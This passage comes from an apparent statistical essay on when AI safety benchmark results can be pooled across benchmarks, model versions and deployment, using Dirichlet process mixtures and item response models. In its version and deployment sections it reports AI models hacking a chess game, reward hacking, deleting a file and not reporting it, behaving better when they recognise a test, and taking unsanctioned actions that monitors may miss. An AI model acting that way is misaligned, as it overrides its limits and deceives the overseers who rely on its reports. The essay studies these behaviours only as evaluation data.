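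The three types are standard requests, contextual requests with a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The standard and contextual dimensions correlate at 0.785, but the standard dimension correlates with copyright at only 0.451 and the contextual dimension at only 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends mostly on whether it memorised the lyric, and much less on whether it treats the request as harmful. Ai2 also found that the copyright items had much less to do with safety than the rest of HarmBench.

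Without the copyright items, the advantage of separate dimensions was much smaller. Splitting standard from contextual requests lowered the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome rose from about 74.6% to 75.7%. The improvement held in all five random splits of the data, but the researchers do not regard it as proof of two different constructs. For many purposes, an evaluator could reasonably remove the copyright items and treat the rest as one result.

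The second test compared language models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same estimated ability. If HarmBench measured only one construct, their chance of passing an item should not depend on the developer. Thirteen items showed a difference between developers when each model had one overall ability estimate, but only one did when each model had a separate estimate for each type of item. Apparently, the overall score had combined different strengths, which made individual items appear to favor one developer. But Stewart and colleagues point out that the separate estimates may also have hidden real differences between the developers. The comparison included only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

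The audit implies that one benchmark's count may already pool results from different types of item. An evaluator should split a benchmark like HarmBench by item type before clustering, because a Dirichlet process mixture can merge results but can't divide them.

### The same responses, scored five ways

A benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, here meaning the judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They ran 13 open-source language models on the prompts from five benchmarks, all of which base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI providers. They scored every response with all five scorers, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. They generated each response only once, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from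 the scoring.

The share of responses labelled unsafe varied more when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed fixed (median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed fixed (9.9 points). However, the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 language models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

In one of the more striking cases, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer labelled 97% of responses to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, because it counts almost any answer as a failure. JailbreakBench's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, labelled about 12% of the same responses unsafe, and StrongREJECT's labelled about 45%.

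JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, each run with its own prompts and scorer, have almost the same average unsafe score (0.201 and 0.211), so a mixture would readily merge them. But the two scorers' scores differ almost fourfold on the ForbiddenQuestions responses. The agreement therefore depends on which prompts are paired with which scorer.

Changing the scorer or the prompts also changed the order of the language models, mostly in the middle of the ranking. The safest model stayed in the top three in every comparison, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Agreement between benchmarks also varied with the type of harm. Benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the average for privacy was 0.29. This was lower than the 0.69 correlation between privacy and other types of harm within the same benchmark. The case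 for pooling results from several benchmarks is therefore stronger for fraud than for privacy.

Desai and colleagues found a similar effect of format. They tested whether two benchmarks correlate more strongly when they share a concept, such as refusal, or a scoring format, such as multiple choice. A shared format had twice the effect of a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified formats only by whether a language model was the judge, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

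Measured safety can change with the test format even when the questions stay the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. The open-ended version raised measured safety by 19.6 percentage points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and by 4.8 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so these gaps reflect both format and scoring, not a change in the models' safety. With enough trials, a Dirichlet process mixture would put two such versions of the same test in different clusters.

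### Clustering on profiles

To group benchmarks by what they measure, a mixture needs each benchmark's profile, meaning its failure rates across many language models. Each column in the invented table is a profile.

The simplest extension would require each language model to have the same failure rate on every benchmark in a cluster. The Bayes factor for merging two benchmarks is then the product of the Bayes factors for the individual models. Over the four invented models, the evidence is about 4 to 1 against merging the plain and harmless benchmarks, and almost 3 million to 1 against merging the plain and disguised ones. This version uses more data but makes the original mistake worse, because it still groups benchmarks by how close their failure rates are rather than by whether those rates rise and fall together across models.

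*A nonparametric variable clustering model*, by Palla, Knowles and Ghahramani, describes the same problem for measurements in general. If one variable is always twice another, or always its negative, the two are perfectly correlated, but an ordinary Dirichlet process mixture would probably separate them. The paper's model still uses the Chinese restaurant process to assign variables to clusters, but each cluster has an underlying trait instead of a common value.

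They worked with continuous data and noted that a logistic formula would extend the model to yes-or-no outcomes. For $y_{ij}$ failures in $n_{ij}$ trials on benchmark $i$ by language model $j$, it could look like this:

$$y_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{ij}, \theta_{ij}), \qquad \text{logit}(\theta_{ij}) = \mu_i + g_i\,x_{c_i j} + e_{ij}.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $c_i$ is the cluster of benchmark $i$.
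- $x_{kj}$ is language model $j$'s position on the trait of cluster $k$, drawn from a standard normal distribution.
- $\mu_i$ is the benchmark's own level, so benchmarks in a cluster can have very different failure rates.
- $g_i$ is the loading, which sets how strongly the benchmark responds to the trait and in which direction.
- $e_{ij}$ is a normal error with variance $\tau_i^2$, for whatever is peculiar to one benchmark and one language model.

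Given all these quantities, the likelihood is just the product of the binomial probabilities. To compare partitions, one has to average over the unknown traits, levels and loadings. If cluster $k$ contains $m_k$ benchmarks, the posterior probability of a partition is proportional to

$$\alpha^K \prod_{k=1}^{K} (m_k-1)!\,L_k,$$

$$L_k = \int \Big[\prod_j \int \prod_{i \in k} P(y_{ij} \mid \mu_i, g_i, x)\,\phi(x)\,dx\Big] \prod_{i \in k} p(\mu_i)\,p(g_i)\,d\mu_i\,dg_i,$$

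where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $P(y_{ij} \mid \mu_i, g_i, x)$ is the binomial probability averaged over the error. The prior on partitions is the same as before. Only the measure of fit has changed, from "do these counts suit one rate?" to "do these profiles suit one trait?" The integrals have no simple formula, so a sampler has to draw the traits and loadings along with the partition.

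The error term affects the clusters. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench each have hundreds of items, so chance has little effect on a language model's score. Without the error term, the correlation of 0.89 between the two benchmarks could count as evidence for two separate traits just because it is not closer to 1.

In the invented data, every language model's log-odds of failure are about 1.5 higher on the disguised benchmark than on the plain one. Equal loadings and different levels therefore fit the two benchmarks almost perfectly. The harmless benchmark fits the same trait with a negative loading, so it would probably join the cluster too. Because benchmarks in the same cluster may reward opposite behaviour, an evaluator needs to check the signs of the loadings before pooling results.

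Desai and colleagues tried a simpler version of this comparison on pairs of benchmarks, checking whether one shared ability or two separate ones better predicted held-out responses. Using separate abilities improved predictions about three times as much for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark as for two refusal benchmarks. But their shared-ability model can't represent an inverse relationship, so we would also expect this result if a single trait raised scores on one benchmark and lowered them on the other.

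The profile model allows each benchmark only one trait, although XSTest seems to depend on two. It also assumes that different traits are unrelated, although Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm. Palla and colleagues tested their version of the model on the activity of 226 genes in 251 people. It predicted held-out values better than an ordinary Dirichlet process mixture, but worse than a model that let each gene depend on several factors. They accept the lower accuracy because separate groups are easier to interpret.

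Shared scorers are a more serious problem, since they can make profiles similar for reasons unrelated to safety. One remedy is to add a second trait for each scorer to represent how a language model's answering style affects that scorer's judgements. The data can separate the two traits only if benchmarks that measure the same construct use different scorers and benchmarks that measure different constructs share a scorer. The design used by Khan and Hadfield-Menell provides this kind of data, but a collection in which every benchmark uses its own scorer may not.

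### Clustering single items

An evaluator who has results for individual items could cluster the items instead of whole benchmarks. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Item Response Modeling Approach for Clustering Items and Individuals* (Hu, Ma and Paek, 2020) uses a mixture of finite mixtures to group test questions by difficulty and test-takers by ability at the same time. In 100 simulated tests with 60 questions, 200 test-takers, and three true levels of difficulty and three of ability, the method found the right number of question clusters every time and the right number of test-taker clusters about 60% of the time.

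Their model assumes that every question measures the same ability, so its clusters contain equally hard questions. A question's difficulty is analogous to a benchmark's failure rate, and clustering on it would again group unrelated things. Discrimination is the useful parameter for finding constructs. In a model with several dimensions, each question has one discrimination value per dimension, and together these values show which traits affect responses to the question and in which direction. A Dirichlet process mixture could group questions by the pattern of these values and ignore difficulty.

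Grouping the language models the same way is less attractive. *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) argues against placing a Dirichlet process directly on abilities, because it would give some test-takers exactly the same ability. This is unrealistic and can prevent a test from distinguishing between those test-takers.

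### Correlated benchmarks can have different failure rates

Two benchmarks can measure the same trait at very different levels of difficulty, because adding a constant to one set of scores does not change its correlation with the other. In the invented table, model 3 fails on 8% of plain harmful requests and 28% of disguised ones. Pooling the counts gives a failure rate of 18%, which is inaccurate for both benchmarks.

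Both benchmarks give information about the same trait. Suppose a fifth language model fails on 6% of the plain requests and has not yet been tested on the disguised ones. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds gives a predicted failure rate of about 22% on the disguised requests. The first result therefore helps to estimate the second, even though the two rates are far apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly links benchmarks on a common scale, giving each its own difficulty and slope, but the fit is sensitive to which benchmarks are included.

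Counts from different benchmarks can be combined into one failure rate only if the benchmarks measure the same trait in the same direction and the language model being tested fails at about the same rate on each. These requirements are stricter than those for combining information. An evaluator could check the first condition with profiles from many language models, then apply the mixture used for A, B and C within each group of benchmarks that passes.

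### Which language models are in the sample?

A correlation between benchmarks describes a particular set of language models. In the profile model, if two benchmarks have the same loading $g$ and error variance $\tau^2$, their correlation on the log-odds scale is

$$\rho = \frac{g^2 v}{g^2 v + \tau^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the trait among the models tested. Suppose the correlation is 0.89 in a varied set. In a set with half the standard deviation it would be 0.67, and with a third it would be 0.47, although nothing about the benchmarks has changed.

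Including extreme models makes benchmarks look more alike. Three of the 13 language models that Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested were "abliterated", meaning altered to stop them refusing requests. Such models do badly on almost any test of refusal. An evaluator choosing between a few carefully trained models is comparing models that differ much less, so a strong correlation across a wide range of models offers little assurance that the benchmarks will agree on those few.

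Easy benchmarks have a similar problem. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of 77 language models had safety scores above 95% on one dataset of harmful requests. Item response theory still showed differences between them, but those differences depend on a small number of failures.

The sign of a correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are sampled. When language models differ mainly in strictness, the stricter ones do better on refusal tests and worse on over-refusal tests, so the scores are negatively correlated. If newer models were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, they would do better on both tests, and a sample of old and new models could show a positive correlation. Desai and colleagues split their sample at October 2024 and report that their findings held in both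 halves, although the halves contained only 27 and 26 models.

High correlations between benchmarks can arise by chance when very few models have been tested on both. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) searched 133 benchmarks for the best predictor of each and found a median correlation of 0.97, but some pairs had only five language models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, about 7% of the time, so a search through 132 such candidates would almost always find at least one correlation that high. According to the paper, some of its high correlations between different categories reflect the sample and not a meaningful relationship.

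Using six language models and four safety benchmarks, Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to either support a single score or rule it out.

There is also less independent evidence than the number of language models suggests. Of the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 belong to the Qwen family, and related models tend to share training data and methods. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn more generally that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. A profile mixture that treated every language model as independent would understate the uncertainty in its clusters. Desai and colleagues accounted for this dependence by resampling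 whole families of models to calculate intervals for their correlations. An evaluator could do the same with co-clustering probabilities to see which clusters depend on a single family.

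## Can results from successive versions of a model be pooled?

Testing every new release of a model from scratch is expensive, so evaluators may want to add the counts from earlier releases to the new ones. The benchmark usually stays the same, which removes some doubt about whether the results measure the same thing. But the basic Dirichlet process mixture ignores the order of the releases.

### Four releases on a slope

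Suppose four successive releases fail 12, 9, 6 and 3 times in 100 trials on one benchmark. With a flat base distribution, the Bayes factor for merging is about 7.3 for releases 1 and 2, 7.9 for 2 and 3, and 8.3 for 3 and 4. Each pair of consecutive releases therefore seems to share a failure rate, but the Bayes factor for releases 1 and 4 is 0.59, which slightly favours separate rates.

No partition can agree with all four comparisons, because if each release shares a rate with the next, the first also shares a rate with the last. At α = 1, the mixture gives a 60% probability that all four releases belong to a single cluster. If releases 1 and 4 were the only results, they would have a 37% probability of sharing a rate. Including the two releases between them raises that probability to 65%.

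The estimated failure rate for release 4 is then 6.8%, more than twice the 3% observed. If the failures had instead risen from 3 to 12, each partition would have the same probability as its mirror image in the original case. The estimate for the newest release would be 8.9%, and pooling it with the older, safer releases would hide part of the deterioration.

More trials would split the cluster, but the location of the split would not mean much. With 1,000 trials per release and the same observed rates, the evidence favours merging releases 1 and 2 by 2.7 to 1, is nearly even for releases 2 and 3, and is about 4.5 to 1 against merging releases 3 and 4. The rate drops by three percentage points between each pair of successive releases, and the last drop stands out only because a fall from 6% to 3% is proportionally larger than a fall from 12% to 9%.

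### Priors that use order or other facts

Seven of the 15 partitions of four releases group two releases but leave out one that came between them. For example, under {1, 4}, {2, 3}, the failure rate changed after the first release and returned to exactly its old value at the fourth. The basic prior gives these seven partitions a combined probability of 37.5%.

*Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes* (Blei and Frazier, 2009) changed the seating rule for data such as dated news articles, where articles published close together should tend to cluster. Each customer chooses another customer instead of a table, and everyone connected by a chain of choices sits together. Customer $i$ chooses customer $j$ with probability proportional to $f(d_{ij})$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $f$ decreases with distance. A customer chooses nobody with probability proportional to α.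 If customers can choose only earlier arrivals and $f$ is always 1, this is the ordinary Chinese restaurant process.

In the simplest version, each release can link only to the one before it. With $f = 1$ for that link and α = 1, each release stays in its predecessor's cluster with probability 1/2. The eight partitions without gaps then each have prior probability 1/8, and the other seven have probability 0.

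Under this rule, an untested release can affect the grouping of tested ones. If the evaluator learns of another release between releases 1 and 2, the prior probability that those two share a rate falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The ordinary restaurant process doesn't behave this way. Blei and Frazier defend the property by arguing that, when a disease spreads between cities, discovering a city between two others should change our estimate of the chance that the disease travels between them, even if we know nothing about infections there. The property also makes sense for releases, because each update is another chance for the failure rate to change.

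An evaluator may know more than the order. Müller, Quintana and Rosner proposed a prior in 2011 that favours clusters whose members have similar covariates, meaning known characteristics. Page, Quintana and Müller (2019), in *Clustering and Prediction with Variable Dimension Covariates*, write it as

$$P(\text{partition}) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} \alpha\,(m_k-1)!\; g(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ contains the covariates of the members of cluster $k$, and $g$ is larger when they are more alike. Without $g$, this is the ordinary prior on partitions.

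Suppose releases 1 and 2 use one base model (the underlying trained network), and releases 3 and 4 use another. A standard choice of $g$ for a yes-or-no covariate gives 1/3 to a matching pair and 1/6 to a mixed one. The table compares the posterior probabilities under the three priors, all with α = 1:

| Partition | Basic Dirichlet process | Links to previous release only | Base model as covariate |
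|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 60.1% | 30.6% | 46.2% |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 8.7% | 26.6% | 22.3% |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 11.1% | 16.9% | 10.7% |
| {1}, {2, 3, 4} | 10.0% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| All others | 10.1% | 10.7% | 11.3% |
| Estimated failure rate for release 4 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

The alternative priors make complete pooling less likely, but neither finds a clear break, because the counts don't contain one. *Product partition models with correlated parameters*, by Monteiro, Assuncao and Loschi (2011), describes a model better suited to gradual change. The model divides the sequence into blocks of consecutive observations but lets the parameters within a block differ, as long as they stay similar.

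Covariates also help predict which cluster an untested release will join. If the clusters are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, a fifth release has a 40% prior chance of joining each and a 20% chance of starting its own. If it uses the second base model, its chance of joining {3, 4} rises to 60%, and its chance of joining {1, 2} falls to 20%. Developers don't always disclose such facts, but the method described by Page, Quintana and Müller skips missing covariates.

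### Several benchmarks per release

When each release has results on a dozen benchmarks, an evaluator can model how the whole distribution of failure rates changes between releases. Steven MacEachern introduced the dependent Dirichlet process for problems like this in 1999. The reference list of *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) gives a full paper on it, with discussion, as forthcoming in 2026. Release $t$ has its own distribution,

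$$G_t = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty} w_h(t)\,\delta_{\theta_h(t)},$$

where $\delta_{\theta}$ puts all its probability on the rate $\theta$. Each $G_t$ on its own follows an ordinary Dirichlet process, but the weights and rates of different releases are related.

*The Dependent Dirichlet Process and Related Models* (Quintana, Müller and colleagues, 2020) describes two common simplifications. One keeps the weights fixed and lets the rates change, so the rate shared by a cluster of benchmarks could fall from 12% to 3%. The other, which resembles Long's mixture for decoding settings, keeps the rates fixed and lets the weights change, so improvement means that more benchmarks belong to clusters with low rates. The paper notes that fixed rates avoid some extrapolation problems, because every rate in the model comes from observed data.

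These models are less useful if the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the same benchmarks stay grouped together from one release to the next. Page, Quintana and Dahl (2019) found in *Dependent Modeling of Temporal Sequences of Random Partitions* that the groupings can be nearly unrelated even when the distributions are highly correlated. For two items and α = 1, independent partitions at two times have a 50% chance of agreeing on whether the items belong together. A method by Caron and colleagues raises this only to 58% at its strongest dependence.

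Page, Quintana and Dahl therefore model the partitions directly. At each step, every item stays in its group with a chosen probability, and the Chinese restaurant process reassigns the rest. If that probability is 1, the partition never changes. *Informed Random Partition Models with Temporal Dependence* (2023) adds a way to start from a grouping the analyst already believes, such as one established by extensive tests of an older release.

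### A trend instead of clusters

For four results on one benchmark, a simple trend may describe the data better than any partition:

$$\text{logit}(\theta_t) = c + b\,(t - 2.5).$$

The best-fitting curve gives failure rates of 12.6%, 8.4%, 5.5% and 3.6%. The odds of failure fall by about 36% per release, with a 95% interval from 9% to 56%.

We can compare this model with the partitions by averaging over its two unknowns, using a flat prior for the failure rate at the midpoint and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 for the slope $b$. The observed counts are then about 6 times as probable as under complete pooling, the best-fitting of the 15 partitions, and about 15 times as probable as under the Dirichlet process mixture at α = 1. If the slope's prior has a standard deviation of 1 instead, the counts are about 4 times as probable as under complete pooling.

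The invented counts fall by the same amount each time, so a trend was bound to fit them well. If the failures had been 12, 12, 3 and 3, two clusters would describe them more naturally. Predicting from a trend is also risky. The curve puts the fifth release at 2.3%, but the rate could rise again if the developer changed the training method.

### How much do safety results change between versions?

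Published comparisons include some very large changes, in both directions. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts a chess experiment in which the research group Palisade Research told language models to win against an engine they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs, while the later o3 succeeded in hacking it in 88%. An evaluator who applied the older result to the newer model would have badly underestimated how often it hacked the game.

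More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task (reward hacking), averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and didn't report it.

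Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Even if each of the 25 scenarios counts as only one trial, with roughly 16 failures for Flash and 2 for Neon, the evidence favors different rates by more than 2,000 to 1. But the two models differ in tier as well as generation, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of an update. Rates among the Gemini 4 models alone ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

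Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are a better comparison because they belong to the same tier. Faisal reports cheating rates of 14.1% and 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for the newer model. Each scenario was run five times. If all the runs were independent, the counts would be about 18 and 5 in 125, and the Bayes factor would be about 5 to 1 against merging. If each model usually cheated in all five runs of a scenario or in none, the evidence would be closer to that from counts of 4 and 1 in 25, and the Bayes factor would be about 2 to 1 in favour of merging.

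The same update had mixed effects on other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Its results on child safety were comparable. In tests of agents, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. An evaluator therefore has to decide separately for each kind of test whether two versions are similar enough to pool.

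### When the same test measures something else

A new version can also change what a benchmark measures. If the questions are public, they may enter the training data of later models, which could then score well without being any safer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

Newer models may also be better at recognising tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, which it calls very tentative, comparing two versions of Claude Fable on a task with a tempting shortcut. Version 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and version 5.2 in 34%. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rates were 53% and 7%. The measured improvement was twice as large when the models were told about the test, so a newer version's failure rate may be lower partly because it recognises the test, and not only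 because it is less inclined to cheat.

Agreement on one test also doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a mixture would readily merge them. But on an unfinished benchmark that peralice helped to run, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

### What would justify carrying an old result forward?

Some updates, such as a price change, leave the model's weights, instructions and safety filters exactly as they were. Trials from before such an update count in full, provided the conditions of use are also the same. After any retraining, the value of the old trials depends on how much retraining usually changes the failure rate.

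A simple model adds a random shift to the log-odds of failure at each update, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. If the old result had $n$ trials and a failure rate of $\theta$, it is worth approximately

$$\frac{n}{1 + n\,\theta(1-\theta)\,s^2}$$

trials of the new version. For an old result of 30 failures in 1,000 trials, or 3%, this gives:

| Typical shift $s$ | Range for the new rate (one standard deviation) | Value of the 1,000 old trials |
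|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5% to 3.6% | 462 trials |
| 0.5 | 1.8% to 4.9% | 121 trials |
| 1.0 | 1.1% to 7.8% | 33 trials |

At $s = 1$, even a million old trials would be worth only about 34 new ones. The fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was about 1.3 on this scale, and the rise from o1-preview to o3 was at least 2.5. Both shifts were conspicuous, so they probably overstate the usual shift. An evaluator could estimate $s$ from earlier updates of the same model on the same benchmark, if there have been enough.

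Retesting the new version on part of the benchmark gives more direct evidence. Suppose it fails once in 50 trials. The Bayes factor in favor of pooling this result with the old version's 30 failures in 1,000 trials is about 17, and pooling narrows the 95% interval for the new version's failure rate from 0.5%–10.4% to about 2%–4%. But if the new version's true failure rate were 6%, double the old version's observed rate, there would be about a 19% chance of seeing at most one failure in 50 trials.

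Fifty trials are also too few to outweigh a large old result. If the new version fails 5 times in 50, the probability of a shared rate is still 45% at α = 1, and the estimated failure rate is 7.9%, below the observed 10%. With 10 failures in 100, the evidence is about 7 to 1 against merging. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand what increase would matter and run enough new trials to detect it from those trials alone. A cap on borrowing, like the one Zhou and colleagues used in basket trials, would stop a large old result from outweighing the new trials.

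Old results can also support a broader judgement without adding to the count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that the models it covers are unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment. It lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the next month, it ran new tests before keeping its overall assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

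## Can test results be pooled with results from deployment?

Suppose a model has no failures in 2,000 tests, and reviewers then find 1 failure in the 100 deployment sessions they read. With a flat base distribution, the Bayes factor for merging the two results is

$$\frac{2{,}001 \times 101}{2{,}101} \times \frac{100}{2{,}100} \approx 96.2 \times 0.048 \approx 4.6.$$

The second factor is the chance that, if all 2,100 trials share one failure rate, a single failure would fall in the 100 deployment sessions. That chance is only 1 in 21, but the preference for the simpler explanation outweighs it. At α = 1, the probability that the two results share a rate is 82%.

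If test and deployment results share a failure rate, the estimated deployment rate is 0.10%. If they don't, the estimate uses the deployment data alone and is 1.96%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each case, is 0.43%. Using this average instead of the deployment data alone lowers the expected number of failures in 100,000 sessions from about 1,960 to about 430. Averaging over the two cases also lowers the probability that the deployment rate exceeds 1% from 73% to 13%.

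The 0.43% average is also far from both of the rates it combines. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, and this measure makes the difference easier to see. The probability of completing 1,000 deployment sessions without a failure is 46% if the test and deployment rates are equal and under 1% if they differ.

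### How clean tests dilute a warning

The dilution depends on the number of clean tests, but more tests do not always make it worse:

| Clean tests | Merging Bayes factor | Probability of a shared rate | Estimated deployment failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.96% |
| 100 | 25 | 96% | 1.03% |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 89% | 0.37% |
| 2,000 | 4.6 | 82% | 0.43% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 50% | 1.00% |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 9% | 1.78% |

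The estimate is lowest at around 1,000 clean tests, which is enough to outweigh 100 deployment sessions once the results merge but too few to make a shared rate implausible. With 100,000 clean tests, the mixture would mostly keep the deployment result separate, but few safety benchmarks are anywhere near that large.

The estimate also depends on how the evaluator divides up the tests. If the same 2,000 tests came from ten benchmarks of 200 each, the ten results would almost certainly form one cluster. Before anyone looks at the counts, a new result is more likely to join a larger cluster, so the odds that the deployment result joins this one would be 10 to 1 instead of even. The estimated deployment failure rate would fall to about 0.14%.

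As with A and B, a base distribution that favours low failure rates makes the mixture less likely to merge the test and deployment results. Under Beta(1, 9), the Bayes factor falls to 0.59 and the estimated deployment failure rate rises to 1.18%.

None of these calculations uses any information about how the tests resemble deployment, or how they don't.

### Users and tasks

Test prompts and real requests come from different people with different aims. Software engineers describe real use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the kinds of input a program will receive. A program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another because the groups ask it to do different things.

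Testers often use language models to play the part of users. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers also asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. Agents did consistently worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, so one average rate would have been wrong for both groups.

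Some kinds of behaviour are missing from public tests. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities in a taxonomy from the EU's AI Act. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

### Tools, safeguards and scaffolds

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its progress and turns its outputs into actions. Tests and deployment often use different scaffolds. Testers may also remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes "deliberately permissive conditions" in which models have open internet access and some safety filters are off.

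In 9 of 43 runs (21%) of one such test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic notes that the cyber safeguards it deploys with its general-release models were off. The rate is a serious finding about the model, but it doesn't estimate how often a product with those safeguards would fail. Pooling these runs with sessions from such a product would make both failure rates harder to interpret.

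Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much the conditions of a test matter. Their main data set has 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. (They counted one model at two reasoning-effort settings as two models.) A hierarchical model divided the variation in success, on the log-odds scale, among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
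|---|---|
| Benchmark | 29.9% |
| Task within a benchmark | 29.7% |
| Scaffold | 4.0% |
| Model | 3.2% |
| Scaffolds doing better on some tasks than others | 5.5% |
| Models doing better on some tasks than others | 4.0% |
| Scaffolds doing better on some benchmarks than others | 3.1% |
| Other combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark | 3.9% |
| Unexplained | 16.8% |

The benchmark accounts for about nine times as much variation as the model. The scaffold's share is slightly larger than the model's, but that estimate is uncertain because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Scaffolds seem to affect which tasks an agent solves more than how many it solves.

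Hardy and colleagues also separate the reliability of rankings from the reliability of scores. A harder set of tasks or a worse scaffold can lower every model's score without changing the order of the models. On all nine benchmarks the scores were less reliable than the rankings, and on several the reliability of the scores was close to zero. A deployment failure rate is a score, so an evaluator who wants to predict one from tests needs the less reliable kind of result.

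More tests of the same kind would help little. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the rankings would still depend on the choice of scaffold.

These outcomes are task successes, not safety failures, and the shares could be quite different for safety failures. Hardy and colleagues also point out that predicting results on similar tasks does not show that a benchmark represents real use. Deployment may differ from all nine benchmarks more than the benchmarks differ from one another.

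### Which failures do reviewers find?

A test usually has a fixed scoring rule, whereas in deployment somebody has to notice that something went wrong. Suppose reviewers catch a fraction $d$ of the real failures and wrongly record a fraction $f$ of the harmless sessions as failures. The rate they record is then

$$d\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

If they catch only half of the failures and flag no harmless sessions, a recorded rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%. If they wrongly flag 1% of harmless sessions, 100 sessions will contain one recorded failure on average even if the model never fails. The conclusion in the worked case depends entirely on one session, so a second careful reading of that session could change it more than any reasonable choice of α.

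Reviewers may also be more likely to miss failures that the model's reasoning makes look justified. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was attacking were simulated. They cite an analysis in which Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably not have flagged similar behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

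Test scoring also has problems. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 report no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Caban suggests that such problems compound, so a test that keeps 70% of the relevant signal in its tasks, 80% in its simulated users and 75% in its scoring would keep at most 42% overall. Caban presents this as a rough, unproven bound, and it doesn't indicate whether the measured failure rate is too high or too low.

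### Which sessions do reviewers read?

One failure in 100 reviewed sessions gives an estimate of the deployment failure rate only if the 100 sessions are a random sample. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 sessions, and reviewers read 80 of the flagged sessions and 20 of the others. They find one failure, in a flagged session. The estimated failure rate among flagged sessions is 1 in 80, but these are only 1% of all sessions, so they contribute about 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. The other 99% of sessions could have a failure rate as high as about 16%, because reviewers read only 20 of them and found no failures.

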